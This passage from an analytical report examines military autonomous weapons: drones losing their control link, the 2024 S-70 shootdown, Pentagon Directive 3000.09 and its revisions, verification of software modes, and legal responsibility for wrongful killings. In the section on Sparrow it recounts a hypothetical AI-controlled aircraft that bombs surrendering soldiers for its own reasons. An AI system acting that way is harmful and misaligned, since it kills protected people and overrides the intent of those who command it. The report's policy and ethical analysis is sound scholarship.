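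The hardest case is when the link fails after the pilot has approved an attack but before the drone has carried it out. The software could treat the approval as still valid and fire, or treat it as lapsed and turn back. Pentagon policy bars semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets once they lose contact, but firing at the approved target would not break that rule. Having approvals expire after a set time would limit the danger of firing on an outdated one, but it would also let some enemies escape by jamming the link.

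Safety software helps only partly. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* describes programs that monitor an autonomous system as it runs, keep it within tested limits, and switch it to a fallback mode or hand control back to a person when needed. Without a communications link, the software can't hand control back, so the fallback mode has to be safe on its own. The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) urged the Air Force to plan for flying without communications and to let pilots change how closely they control a drone during a mission.

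Commanders have a financial reason to prefer that a CCA return to base. An Air Force colonel said in June 2026 that each one costs about a third as much as an F-35A, which would be roughly $28 million.

### The S-70 over Kostiantynivka

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian combat drone, the S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka. The S-70 weighs more than 20 tonnes, and Russia had only a handful. Videos show a missile from the rear aircraft hitting the drone ahead of it. *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage, including a largely intact outer wing. Kyiv Post reports that the drone fell on a house and that the debris contained the remains of a 250-kilogram glide bomb, so the drone was probably armed.

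Most of the rest is inference. The fighter was probably an Su-57, which Russia had flown with the S-70 in trials, though Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, could not identify it for certain from the video. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reported that neither government had officially explained the incident. British defence intelligence thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone and waited until the last moment to destroy it, according to Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure*. This explanation is the most convincing because the pilot used a short-range missile, so he was close enough that he was unlikely to have misidentified the drone, and Russia had no other obvious reason to destroy a rare aircraft where Ukraine could collect the pieces.

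Nobody has established why control failed. Analysts quoted by the BBC suspected Ukrainian jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* relays a different account from Defence Blog, in which a technical fault cut the drone off from its operator. In radio intercepts, panicked commanders supposedly suggested that the fighter pilot push the drone off course with his wing. This account is possible but unconfirmed.

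Jamming alone would not explain the drone's path, because a drone with working lost-link behaviour should have circled or gone home. It may have had no such program, or the program may have failed. It might also have received false satellite signals and miscalculated its route to base. A fault in the flight controls would have looked the same from the ground. Investigators would need the S-70's flight computer or the Russian controllers' records to determine the cause.

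The drone came down about 16 kilometres beyond the front line. A jet flying at 800 km/h, a normal speed, covers that distance in 72 seconds. Russian commanders hoping to regain contact may therefore have had little more than a minute after the drone crossed the front to give up and order it shot down. They also had a crewed fighter close behind it, and an air force that sends drones ahead of its pilots could not count on that.

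The S-70 was dangerous because it was heavy, armed and flying where nobody could direct it. There is no evidence that it chose a target or tried to attack anyone.

### The X-47B and the tanker that replaced it

The US Navy had shown in 2013 that a combat drone could deal with a fault more safely. On 10 July its X-47B, an experimental jet built by Northrop Grumman, landed by itself twice on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush. Carrier landings are among the hardest manoeuvres in flying. On a third approach the jet detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, diverted to an airfield on the Virginia coast and landed safely. Operators monitored it throughout but did not steer it with a stick. In 2015 the X-47B also refuelled from a tanker in flight.

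The X-47B had two weapon bays, but the Navy never armed it. The Navy planned to follow it with a surveillance and strike drone under the UCLASS programme, which stalled in a disagreement over the aircraft's purpose. Some Navy planners wanted a relatively cheap drone that could watch an area for many hours. Senator John McCain and other members of Congress wanted a far more expensive stealthy bomber that could get through modern air defences.

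In February 2016 the Pentagon ended the argument by turning the project into a tanker, later named the MQ-25. Navy leaders said F/A-18 fighters were spending 20 to 30 per cent of their sorties refuelling other aircraft, which wore them out and kept them from combat. A drone could take over that work and let the fighters reach targets several hundred kilometres farther away. A tanker also needed less stealth than a bomber, so it would be cheaper and quicker to build. Boeing won the contract in 2018.

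These official reasons did not include doubts about autonomy. The Navy kept the autonomous flying, since the MQ-25 also has to operate from a carrier without a pilot on board. In 2015 Navy Secretary Ray Mabus had predicted that the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the service bought. Some analysts suspected that naval aviators had resisted a drone that might take their jobs. Such resistance may have made the tanker easier to accept, but the dispute over cost and purpose is enough to explain the decision.

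## Rules for approving a weapon whose autonomy level can change

Officials approve a weapon as it is when they examine it. Afterwards, a software company can send an update, a unit can fit a new radio, or a commander can drop the step in which an operator confirms each target. Someone then has to decide whether the approval still holds. The Pentagon has published unusually detailed rules for this in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. In June 2026, the president ordered another rewrite.

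### Which weapons need senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing, testing and legal checks. Autonomous weapons, including any with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, also need a senior review unless their intended use is exempt. In that review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition must then approve it before fielding.

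At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and lets the weapon finish each attack within the time and area the commander intended. At the second, they look for results from realistic tests that include enemy interference, and for a way to detect later changes in how and where troops use the weapon. The Department of Defense counts a prototype as fielded once it is in operational use, but not while it is part of an experiment. It is therefore debatable whether a trial in a war zone, such as the Uran-9's in Syria, would count as fielding.

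Four uses are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system";
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

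The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), differs on several points that matter for a weapon that changes level.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence without senior review | Weapons at crewed bases or on crewed platforms | Also weapons elsewhere on a network, and weapons guarding uncrewed vehicles |
| Limits on an attack | A "timeframe" that fits the commander's intentions | A "timeframe and geographic area" |
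| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver in an emergency | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

A new weapon similar to Patriot could enter service without the three officials' approval, because its automatic mode would probably be exempt as supervised defence of a base against missiles. The exemption is sensible only if the weapon can tell a missile from a friendly aircraft, which Patriot failed to do in 2003. The weapon would still undergo ordinary testing, and department guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt.

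Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise programme offices, but imposed no major new limits. It is hard to tell how often the department uses the review procedure. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether a senior review has ever stopped one.

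The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 text listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and", while the 2023 text lists four, joined by "or", so a single official can now request one. The military services must still carry out separate legal reviews, but the waiver clause does not mention this duty, and the earlier wording protected legal review more clearly. U.S. Congress' legislative provision *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make notice of such waivers a requirement of federal law.

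### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if contact was lost, for example because of jamming, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage" targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 policy on semi-autonomous weapons has no such sentence. Human Rights Watch's comparison of the two versions lists several deletions but not this one.

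Much of the old rule still applies indirectly. If engineers program a drone to start searching for targets to attack when its link fails, they intend it to act as an autonomous weapon in that mode, so it loses its exemption and needs a senior review. The 2012 text also allowed such a drone if senior officials approved it as an exception to the standard conditions.

The 2012 and 2023 versions differ more over unplanned behaviour. A jammed drone might, for example, lose the truck its pilot marked and lock on to another. The 2012 rule required engineers to design against that outcome whether or not anyone intended it. The 2023 exemption depends on what the department intends the weapon to do, so an accidental switch of target falls under the general duty to minimise failures. That duty requires designers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but the text sets no figure for that level.

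The 2023 text also has a general rule that a weapon must end its attack or get further instructions from an operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. A jammed drone cannot get instructions, so it must end the attack, but the rule does not stop a drone that is still within those limits. The Air Force's new combat drones may not choose new targets after losing their link, but this restriction now comes from treating them as semi-autonomous rather than from a separate rule.

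### Refits, updates and mode switches

The 2023 text covers modified weapons in more detail than its predecessor. It requires a senior review when engineers turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. An autonomous weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved.

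| Change | New senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-programmed drone gets a camera and a control link | No | An operator selects the target |
| A first-person-view drone gets a module that follows a marked target | No | The pilot still selects the target |
| A semi-autonomous munition gets software that picks its own targets | Yes, unless the use is exempt | It has become an autonomous weapon |
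| An approved autonomous weapon gets a retrained recognition program | Only if the difference is substantial | The old approval may still cover it |
| The same weapon moves from a desert to a city | Probably | Its surroundings differ substantially |
| A crew switches an approved weapon from one mode to the other | No | The approval covers both modes |
| A commander drops the approval step on a semi-autonomous weapon | Yes, unless the use is exempt | Commanders need specific approval for such a change |

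The three officials' review depends on who or what chooses the target, and a weapon can become much more dangerous without that changing. The Geran's video link let operators chase moving vehicles, but adding one to an equivalent American weapon would not have required the officials' approval. It would have required a legal review, because the services must conduct one for any "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

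Some refits bring a weapon under the directive for the first time. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably would not cover a drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable until impact. If a workshop adds a computer that takes over steering for the last 400 metres, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and the directive's testing rules apply.

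The testing rules suit software better than the senior review does. Testers must look for new *operating states*, the conditions the system can be in, and for changes in the *state transition matrix*, a table of which states can lead to which others. A simple attack drone might have five states: piloted, cruising without a link, tracking, attacking and returning. Each could lead to the four others, which makes 20 possible transitions. Adding a sixth state, searching, raises the number to 30. Testers would most want to know whether the drone can switch from cruising to searching without an order. In 2012 the rules required testing for every new state. Since 2023 the testing need only be "appropriate and tailored", and the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides what qualifies.

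Updates to recognition software can cause subtler problems. One might help a drone find tanks under camouflage nets but also make it mistake tractors for tanks at dusk. The drone would have the same modes, the same intended targets and much the same algorithm, so a programme office could in good faith consider the change insubstantial. Retesting would reveal the fault only if the tests included tractors at dusk. A long series of small updates is easier to handle, at least in principle, because the directive requires comparison with the weapon that officials approved, not with the previous version.

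Whether a weapon's latent capabilities require senior review depends on the word "intended". If Anduril's Altius can attack alone but the department intends crews always to confirm the target, officials could class it as semi-autonomous and skip the review. The safeguard is then the rule that commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption. That rule could work for a change that a headquarters plans over several weeks, but a crew whose screen goes blank ninety seconds before an attack has no time to consult three senior officials. A mode meant for such emergencies needs approval in advance, or the software should make it unavailable.

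### Tanks that scatter before the drones arrive

A weapon's category can also become unclear because its targets move. In an example Noah Tan gives in Just Security, scouts spot a tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later.

Suppose each tank can drive at 30 km/h. After 20 minutes it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 km, which has an area of π × 10², or about 314 square kilometres. A formation of ten tanks would average one for every 31 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so if the drones need another ten minutes to get there, the radius becomes 15 km and the area about 707 square kilometres. Rivers and woods would reduce these figures, and tanks looking for cover would probably stop much sooner.

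A drone that finds a tank in this area cannot easily determine whether the tank belonged to the formation. Its software may recognise the model, but a model of tank does not count as a "specific target group". The area might also contain tanks from a different enemy unit, or a captured tank that the brigade's own side is now driving. A drone that attacks any tank it finds is selecting targets by type, as an autonomous weapon would.

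Tan asks the Pentagon to clarify the definition, but two other passages in the directive suggest an answer. The first classes homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if troops use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. Good tactics can achieve that against a tight formation sighted two minutes ago, but hardly across 314 square kilometres. Together with the second passage, the stop rule, this suggests that drones should turn back or send a picture home for a new decision if they find the formation gone.

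However, neither passage contains a numerical limit, so a commander could satisfy the stop rule by approving a huge area at the start. A fixed expiry time would be clearer. If approval lapsed five minutes after the last sighting, the tanks could have gone at most 2.5 km, and the search area would be about 20 square kilometres. Keeping a scout drone over the tanks would be better, because an operator could then pick out each one as it moved, but this requires a working link, which the enemy has a strong reason to jam.

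### The 2026 rewrite

President Trump signed the memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. According to CSIS, it gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Each previous version could remain in force for up to ten years. Yearly review suits fast-changing software, but a weapon that takes five years to develop might have to satisfy several versions of the rules.

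The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, still listed the January 2023 version in its *DoW Issuances* in August. It is unclear whether it met the September deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

Some critics believe the department had already weakened the policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, implying that it would reconsider earlier restraints. But the directive containing the human-judgment requirement was still on the official list seven months later, so the January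 orders are better evidence that the department wanted to change the policy than that it had repealed it.

The directive does not require a human operator "in the loop", as Gregory Allen has pointed out, although a defence official told NOTUS in June that it keeps one there (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, according to the senator's office. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but thought Congress could usefully put human judgment into law.

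The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS notes that it does not describe what that judgment would look like. The bill would also make the defence department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a further provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, to keep authority over lethal force with humans. By June the bill had passed a committee but had not reached the Senate floor.

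Incident reports would probably help reviewers more than another mention of "human judgment", a phrase the armed services have argued over since 2012. A report that a drone attacked the wrong truck after losing its link would give reviewers a specific failure to test for. The usefulness of these reports would depend largely on whether crews had to report near misses as well as deaths.

Staff shortages could weaken any set of rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises the main findings. The Pentagon office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A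 council meant to coordinate the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept them from organising meetings.

The audit is relevant to the senior reviews, although it did not examine them, because the directive requires reviewing officials to check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the same plan. They cannot do this properly if the plan is unfinished. The auditors also looked at individual projects, including some for recognising targets. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials acknowledged their AI projects did not always closely follow the guidelines.

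The department also wants to field drones faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drone warfare is due to begin operating by October 2027, with powers like those of a military service. Under the directive, the services develop weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders must use them only as approved. A command that both developed and used drones could update one quickly after a failure, but it would also judge whether its own changes were substantial.

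### Legal reviews and the talks at the United Nations

Other countries' duty to review weapons comes mainly from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must check whether international law would forbid using it. Russia, Ukraine and South Korea have joined. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews.

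Article 36 does not define "new", so an army could regard a sentry gun's automatic mode either as part of a weapon its lawyers reviewed years ago or as a new method of warfare. The second view is more convincing. When an operator chooses the target, the lawyers need to know what the operator can see and understand. The first review may therefore never have examined whether the gun's software can tell a soldier from a farmer, which the lawyers need to know if the gun chooses. The Pentagon's instruction to review any "modification" avoids much of this argument.

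Article 36 also requires states to determine whether the law would forbid a weapon "in some or all circumstances", so lawyers can approve it with conditions. They might accept a gun's unsupervised mode in a fenced strip where no civilians go, but reject it beside an airport road. The article does not require states to publish their reviews, and it provides for no inspector to check whether an army keeps to the conditions.

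In 2013, governments decided to seek agreement on common limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts was still working on a draft text in 2025. Tan attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over definitions. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries in favour of a new treaty by early 2023. The United States opposed a new treaty and in 2021 proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

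American officials argue that existing law and a flexible standard of human judgment are enough. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets that standard to mean, in practice, that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. This reading is stricter than the directive, which does not expressly require an override for every autonomous weapon.

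Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would prohibit weapons that "by their nature" select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. A government could easily evade the first ban with a two-mode weapon by claiming that the weapon by nature waits for an operator. A third provision covers this gap better because it would oblige states to keep meaningful control whenever they use any other autonomous weapon, whatever its design.

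The experts were due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention decides by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but it would bind only the states that joined, and they would still need a way to check one another's weapons.

### Why outsiders cannot check a software mode

Arms control works best with things that inspectors can count or measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can measure launchers. Autonomy is harder to verify because a drone that waits for human approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a technician with a laptop could change one into the other between inspections.

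Inspectors who had the source code would still have to confirm that the weapons in the field run it. A digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program, can show that two copies are identical without revealing what they contain. But if the weapon's own computer reports the fingerprint, an army could program it to report the approved number while running something else. Inspectors would need a chip that both sides trusted, or permission to open weapons they had picked at random.

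Even with the correct code, inspectors may not be able to tell how the weapon will behave. Whether a neural network will mark a tractor as a tank depends on millions of numbers that no one can interpret by reading them, so inspectors would have to run tests. The mode also shows only what the software requires of an operator, not what the operator did.

Armies have good reasons to refuse such access. An enemy could use a drone's recognition code to work out how to disguise a tank, and its lost-link program to predict what it will do when jamming cuts the radio link. The Pentagon's directive requires protection against tampering, and some of the features that keep an enemy out of a captured drone would also keep out an inspector.

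Physical evidence of autonomy is easier to use than evidence about software. Ukrainian specialists found no radio in the wreckage of certain V2U drones, so they could argue that nobody had steered them. They would have learned less from a drone with a working modem, because its software could have either required a person's approval or operated without it. The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya has lasted for years for much the same reason.

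### Logs, locks and repeated tests

A log is the least burdensome remedy. It could record the mode, the state of the link, the picture on the operator's screen, the moment of approval and any later change of target. The 2023 directive already calls for technologies that are "auditable" by relevant personnel, though it does not prescribe such a log. Recording takes none of the crew's time in battle, and the army can keep the file secret until an investigator with a security clearance needs it.

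Logs from these weapons can also be incomplete or missing. An attack drone destroys its own memory when it hits the target, so the ground station has to keep a copy, but jamming stops the drone from sending data just as it begins to act alone. A sturdy memory chip might survive some impacts, but the enemy would find it. The army that holds the file may have a motive to delete it, and digital signatures can expose later editing but cannot restore a deleted record. Recorders also need maintenance to be of any use. None of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was working when it shot down Nathan White's aircraft.

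A limit built into the hardware is harder to bypass than one set in software. Engineers could wire a sentry gun so that current reaches the trigger only while a person holds down a switch. No software update could then make the gun fire without that person, and an inspector could check the wiring without seeing any secret code. This design suits a gun that guards a fence and is connected to a nearby operator by cable, but it suits an attack drone much less, because jamming would make a drone useless if it needed a live signal to explode.

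Wartime workshops can undo hardware limits too. Both armies in Ukraine have added modems or guidance modules to existing drones. A manufacturer could seal the firing circuit so that opening it leaves visible damage. This would help enforce a sales contract in peacetime, but a unit under fire would probably break the seal.

Software that keeps changing needs repeated testing, but testing slows updates. Pentagon reviewers must see proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct faults, and each correction creates a new version to test. If a company sends an update every week and a full field trial takes two weeks, one test team can examine at most half of the versions. The directive's preference for automated tests is therefore reasonable. A simulator can run thousands of attacks overnight to check whether a drone ever fires without approval or hunts after losing its link,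 while the field team concentrates on updates that add a state or a new path between states. Simulators are less reliable at reproducing mud, smoke and unfamiliar vehicles, so some faults will still appear first in combat.

These measures would work better together than alone: hardware locks for fixed guns, expiry times for approved targets, automated tests for every update, and logs that go to investigators outside the unit. The investigators could be domestic. The Government Accountability Office and the armed services committees in Congress already handle secret material, and the Senate's draft would send them more. Domestic oversight would not reassure another country's government, but it would let someone other than the weapon's developer and users ask which mode the weapon was in.

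## Who answers for harm when control moves between person and machine

When a drone or an air defence battery kills people it should not have attacked, responsibility might fall on the operator, the commander, the official who approved the weapon's mode, the developer or the state. Criminal guilt depends largely on what a person knew and intended, and changing the weapon's level of autonomy affects both. An operator who steers a drone into a bus has chosen that target, but if the drone's software picked the bus, perhaps nobody knew it was there. Courts and armies can also wrongly blame an operator who was nominally in control but had little influence over what the weapon did.

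### What the law requires

A war crime is a serious violation of the laws of war for which a person can stand trial. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) explains that prosecutors must normally prove that the accused acted wilfully, meaning intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person knows of a risk and accepts it, whereas a negligent person fails to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Negligence usually leads to military discipline at most, although Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a stricter general test, under which the accused must mean to cause the result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

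| Who | What the law requires | What changes when the machine chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intent or recklessness | The operator may not know what the weapon will attack, so guilt depends on the decision to activate it |
| Commander | Intent or recklessness in giving an order, or failure to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime | The order to use the autonomous mode matters more, and there may be no guilty subordinate |
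| Approving official | Intent or recklessness | The official's judgement of the mode matters more, unless troops altered the weapon afterwards |
| Developer | Intent or recklessness for a crime, less for a compensation claim | A fault in target recognition can determine who dies |
| State | A violation of international law attributable to the state | Very little, because the weapon still belongs to the state's forces |

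Guilt is sometimes easy to assign, whatever the weapon's level of autonomy. Crootof notes that a person is guilty if they program a weapon to massacre villagers or recklessly send one that cannot recognise civilians into a city. Guilt is harder to assign when nobody intended or knowingly risked an atrocity. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that proving intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially difficult when a weapon has misread its sensors or malfunctioned.

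Command responsibility, a doctrine that grew out of the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, covers commanders who let subordinates commit crimes. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinate and known, or had reason to know, of the crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "reason to know" requires information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine could never apply to a fully autonomous weapon, because a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires. If a commander drops the step in which an operator approves each target, there may no longer be a human subordinate whose crime the commander could answer for.

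Software updates make "reason to know" harder to apply. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Crootof, asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. A drone that attacked a tractor in March might run different software by April, and its commander could reasonably believe the update had fixed the fault.

The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in its review. Crootof objects that this amounts to criminal negligence. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that punishing negligence consistently would make every commander a war criminal. Corn's proposal is also harder to apply to weapons that change their level of autonomy, because officials can assess only the modes they know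 about. If a brigade adds a guidance computer in its own workshop, the officials have a good defence.

Developers are more exposed to claims for compensation than to prosecution. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out that tort law, which governs such claims, does not require the same guilty state of mind as criminal law. A refit could still leave the drone's manufacturer and the maker of the guidance module blaming each other. Crootof doesn't consider this a serious obstacle, because courts regularly settle disputes over who caused an accident.

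A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty. Crootof argues that international law should attribute an autonomous weapon's actions to the state that deploys it, which would owe full reparation for any violation. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that United Nations work on these weapons reaffirms that states remain responsible for the AI they deploy in war.

But states often resist admitting fault. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis air defence system, which can also fire by itself, was in a semi-autonomous mode. It had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault, and the Navy publicly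 punished no one. Because the crew had approved the shot, it was possible to identify who had decided to fire, but no one was tried.

### Live video as evidence of intent in Kherson

Remote control was central to a United Nations investigation of Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro River in Ukraine. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, covers attacks from July 2024 onward that killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city of Kherson. Most of the drones were commercial models that Russian units had adapted to drop explosives. Investigators interviewed 91 people, examined more than 300 public videos and identified where 124 of them were filmed.

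The videos came from the drones' own cameras, so they showed roughly what the operators had seen, including people on bicycles, passengers in minibuses and ambulance crews, often in good daylight. In some attacks, operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before releasing the explosive. The Commission concluded that the operators could see their targets were civilian and intended to attack them. It found that Russian forces had committed war crimes and, because the attacks were widespread and systematic, murder as a crime against humanity.

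Nobody appears to have disputed that people were flying these drones, so the Commission did not have to determine the control mode. But human control made the proof of intent much stronger, because the operators watched their victims in real time and chose to strike. Using autonomous drones would not necessarily have protected the people who launched them from liability. Telegram channels linked to the units declared that any vehicle in a "red zone" covering much of the city was a legitimate target. A commander who set autonomous drones to attack every vehicle there would have shown much the same intent.

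The Commission named the Russian formations involved and identified some of their commanders. Its chair, Erik Møse, later explained how investigators traced responsibility from drone operators up to the Kremlin, according to Euromaidan Press' *UN traces Kherson’s “human safari” up the chain of command* (2025).

Convicting the person at the controls is much harder. In June 2025 a Ukrainian court sentenced Stepan Suminin, a Russian corporal, to 12 years in his absence for dropping a grenade from a drone on a married couple in 2023. IWPR's *Ukraine*, an article by a non-profit news organisation, calls this the first conviction of a drone operator in the Kherson region, where the authorities had opened 3,339 cases over drone attacks. Suminin had described the attack in messages to his brother and said that "any male person is a target". Few operators leave such evidence. A regional prosecutor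 said operators are very difficult to identify because they may be 5 to 15 kilometres from the impact.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly answer

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the best-known philosophical argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which they can kill wrongly and nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow starts from the claim that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He then imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for its own reasons, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a targeting error.

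Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish a commander for a choice the machine made. The machine could be punished only if it could suffer, and he doubts that machines will ever be able to.

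He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make enough decisions of their own to escape their commander's control but are not mature enough to bear full moral responsibility. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons. An army could still insist that a commander accept the blame, but that would risk a serious injustice to the commander.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He writes that weapons which merely act without immediate human control raise no new ethical problem. A jammed first-person-view drone that keeps following a marked car is one such weapon. Russia's V2U may select targets by itself, but there is no evidence that it has reasons of its own in Sparrow's sense, so the comparison with artillery is still reasonably apt. The people who launch a V2U choose to use a weapon whose errors they can partly foresee.

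*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One could raise this objection against Sparrow's middle category. If the machine really decides, it seems to be an agent we could blame, and if it does not, the people who built and sent it made the decisions. The comparison with child soldiers is a fair answer, since they decide and we still do not blame them fully. But child soldiers have minds, and Sparrow's argument works only if a machine can resemble them closely enough.

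Müller argues in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that autonomous weapons leave human responsibility intact and make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. That could be true of a weapon that keeps a complete record of its orders and settings, but an attack drone that destroys its memory on impact may leave less evidence than a soldier with witnesses nearby. Crootof accepts that punishing someone for an unforeseeable act would be unjust, but she denies that this makes the weapon unlawful, because the state can still answer for the act.

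Sparrow expected human approval to avoid the problem of assigning responsibility only in the short to medium term. He predicted that fast combat and vulnerable communications would push armies to remove the operator, and jamming in Ukraine has since created that pressure. He also doubted that approval would always make the operator responsible, since a pilot may rely on a computer to label an aircraft as hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

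### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the position of people like that pilot. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from a misleading gauge that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that focusing on them obscured the role of the designers who left out the indicator and the managers who tolerated weeks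 of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The same pattern can occur with a weapon if its operator must approve targets without the means to check them. *Moral Crumple Zones* identifies a way blame can be misplaced but does not establish how often this happens. Not all military cases fit the pattern. The Patriot crews of 2003 were not disciplined, and the Vincennes crew was not publicly punished. Armed forces may protect their operators to protect themselves. The risk of misplaced blame is probably greater when a foreign court or an angry public wants a culprit and can name only the operator.

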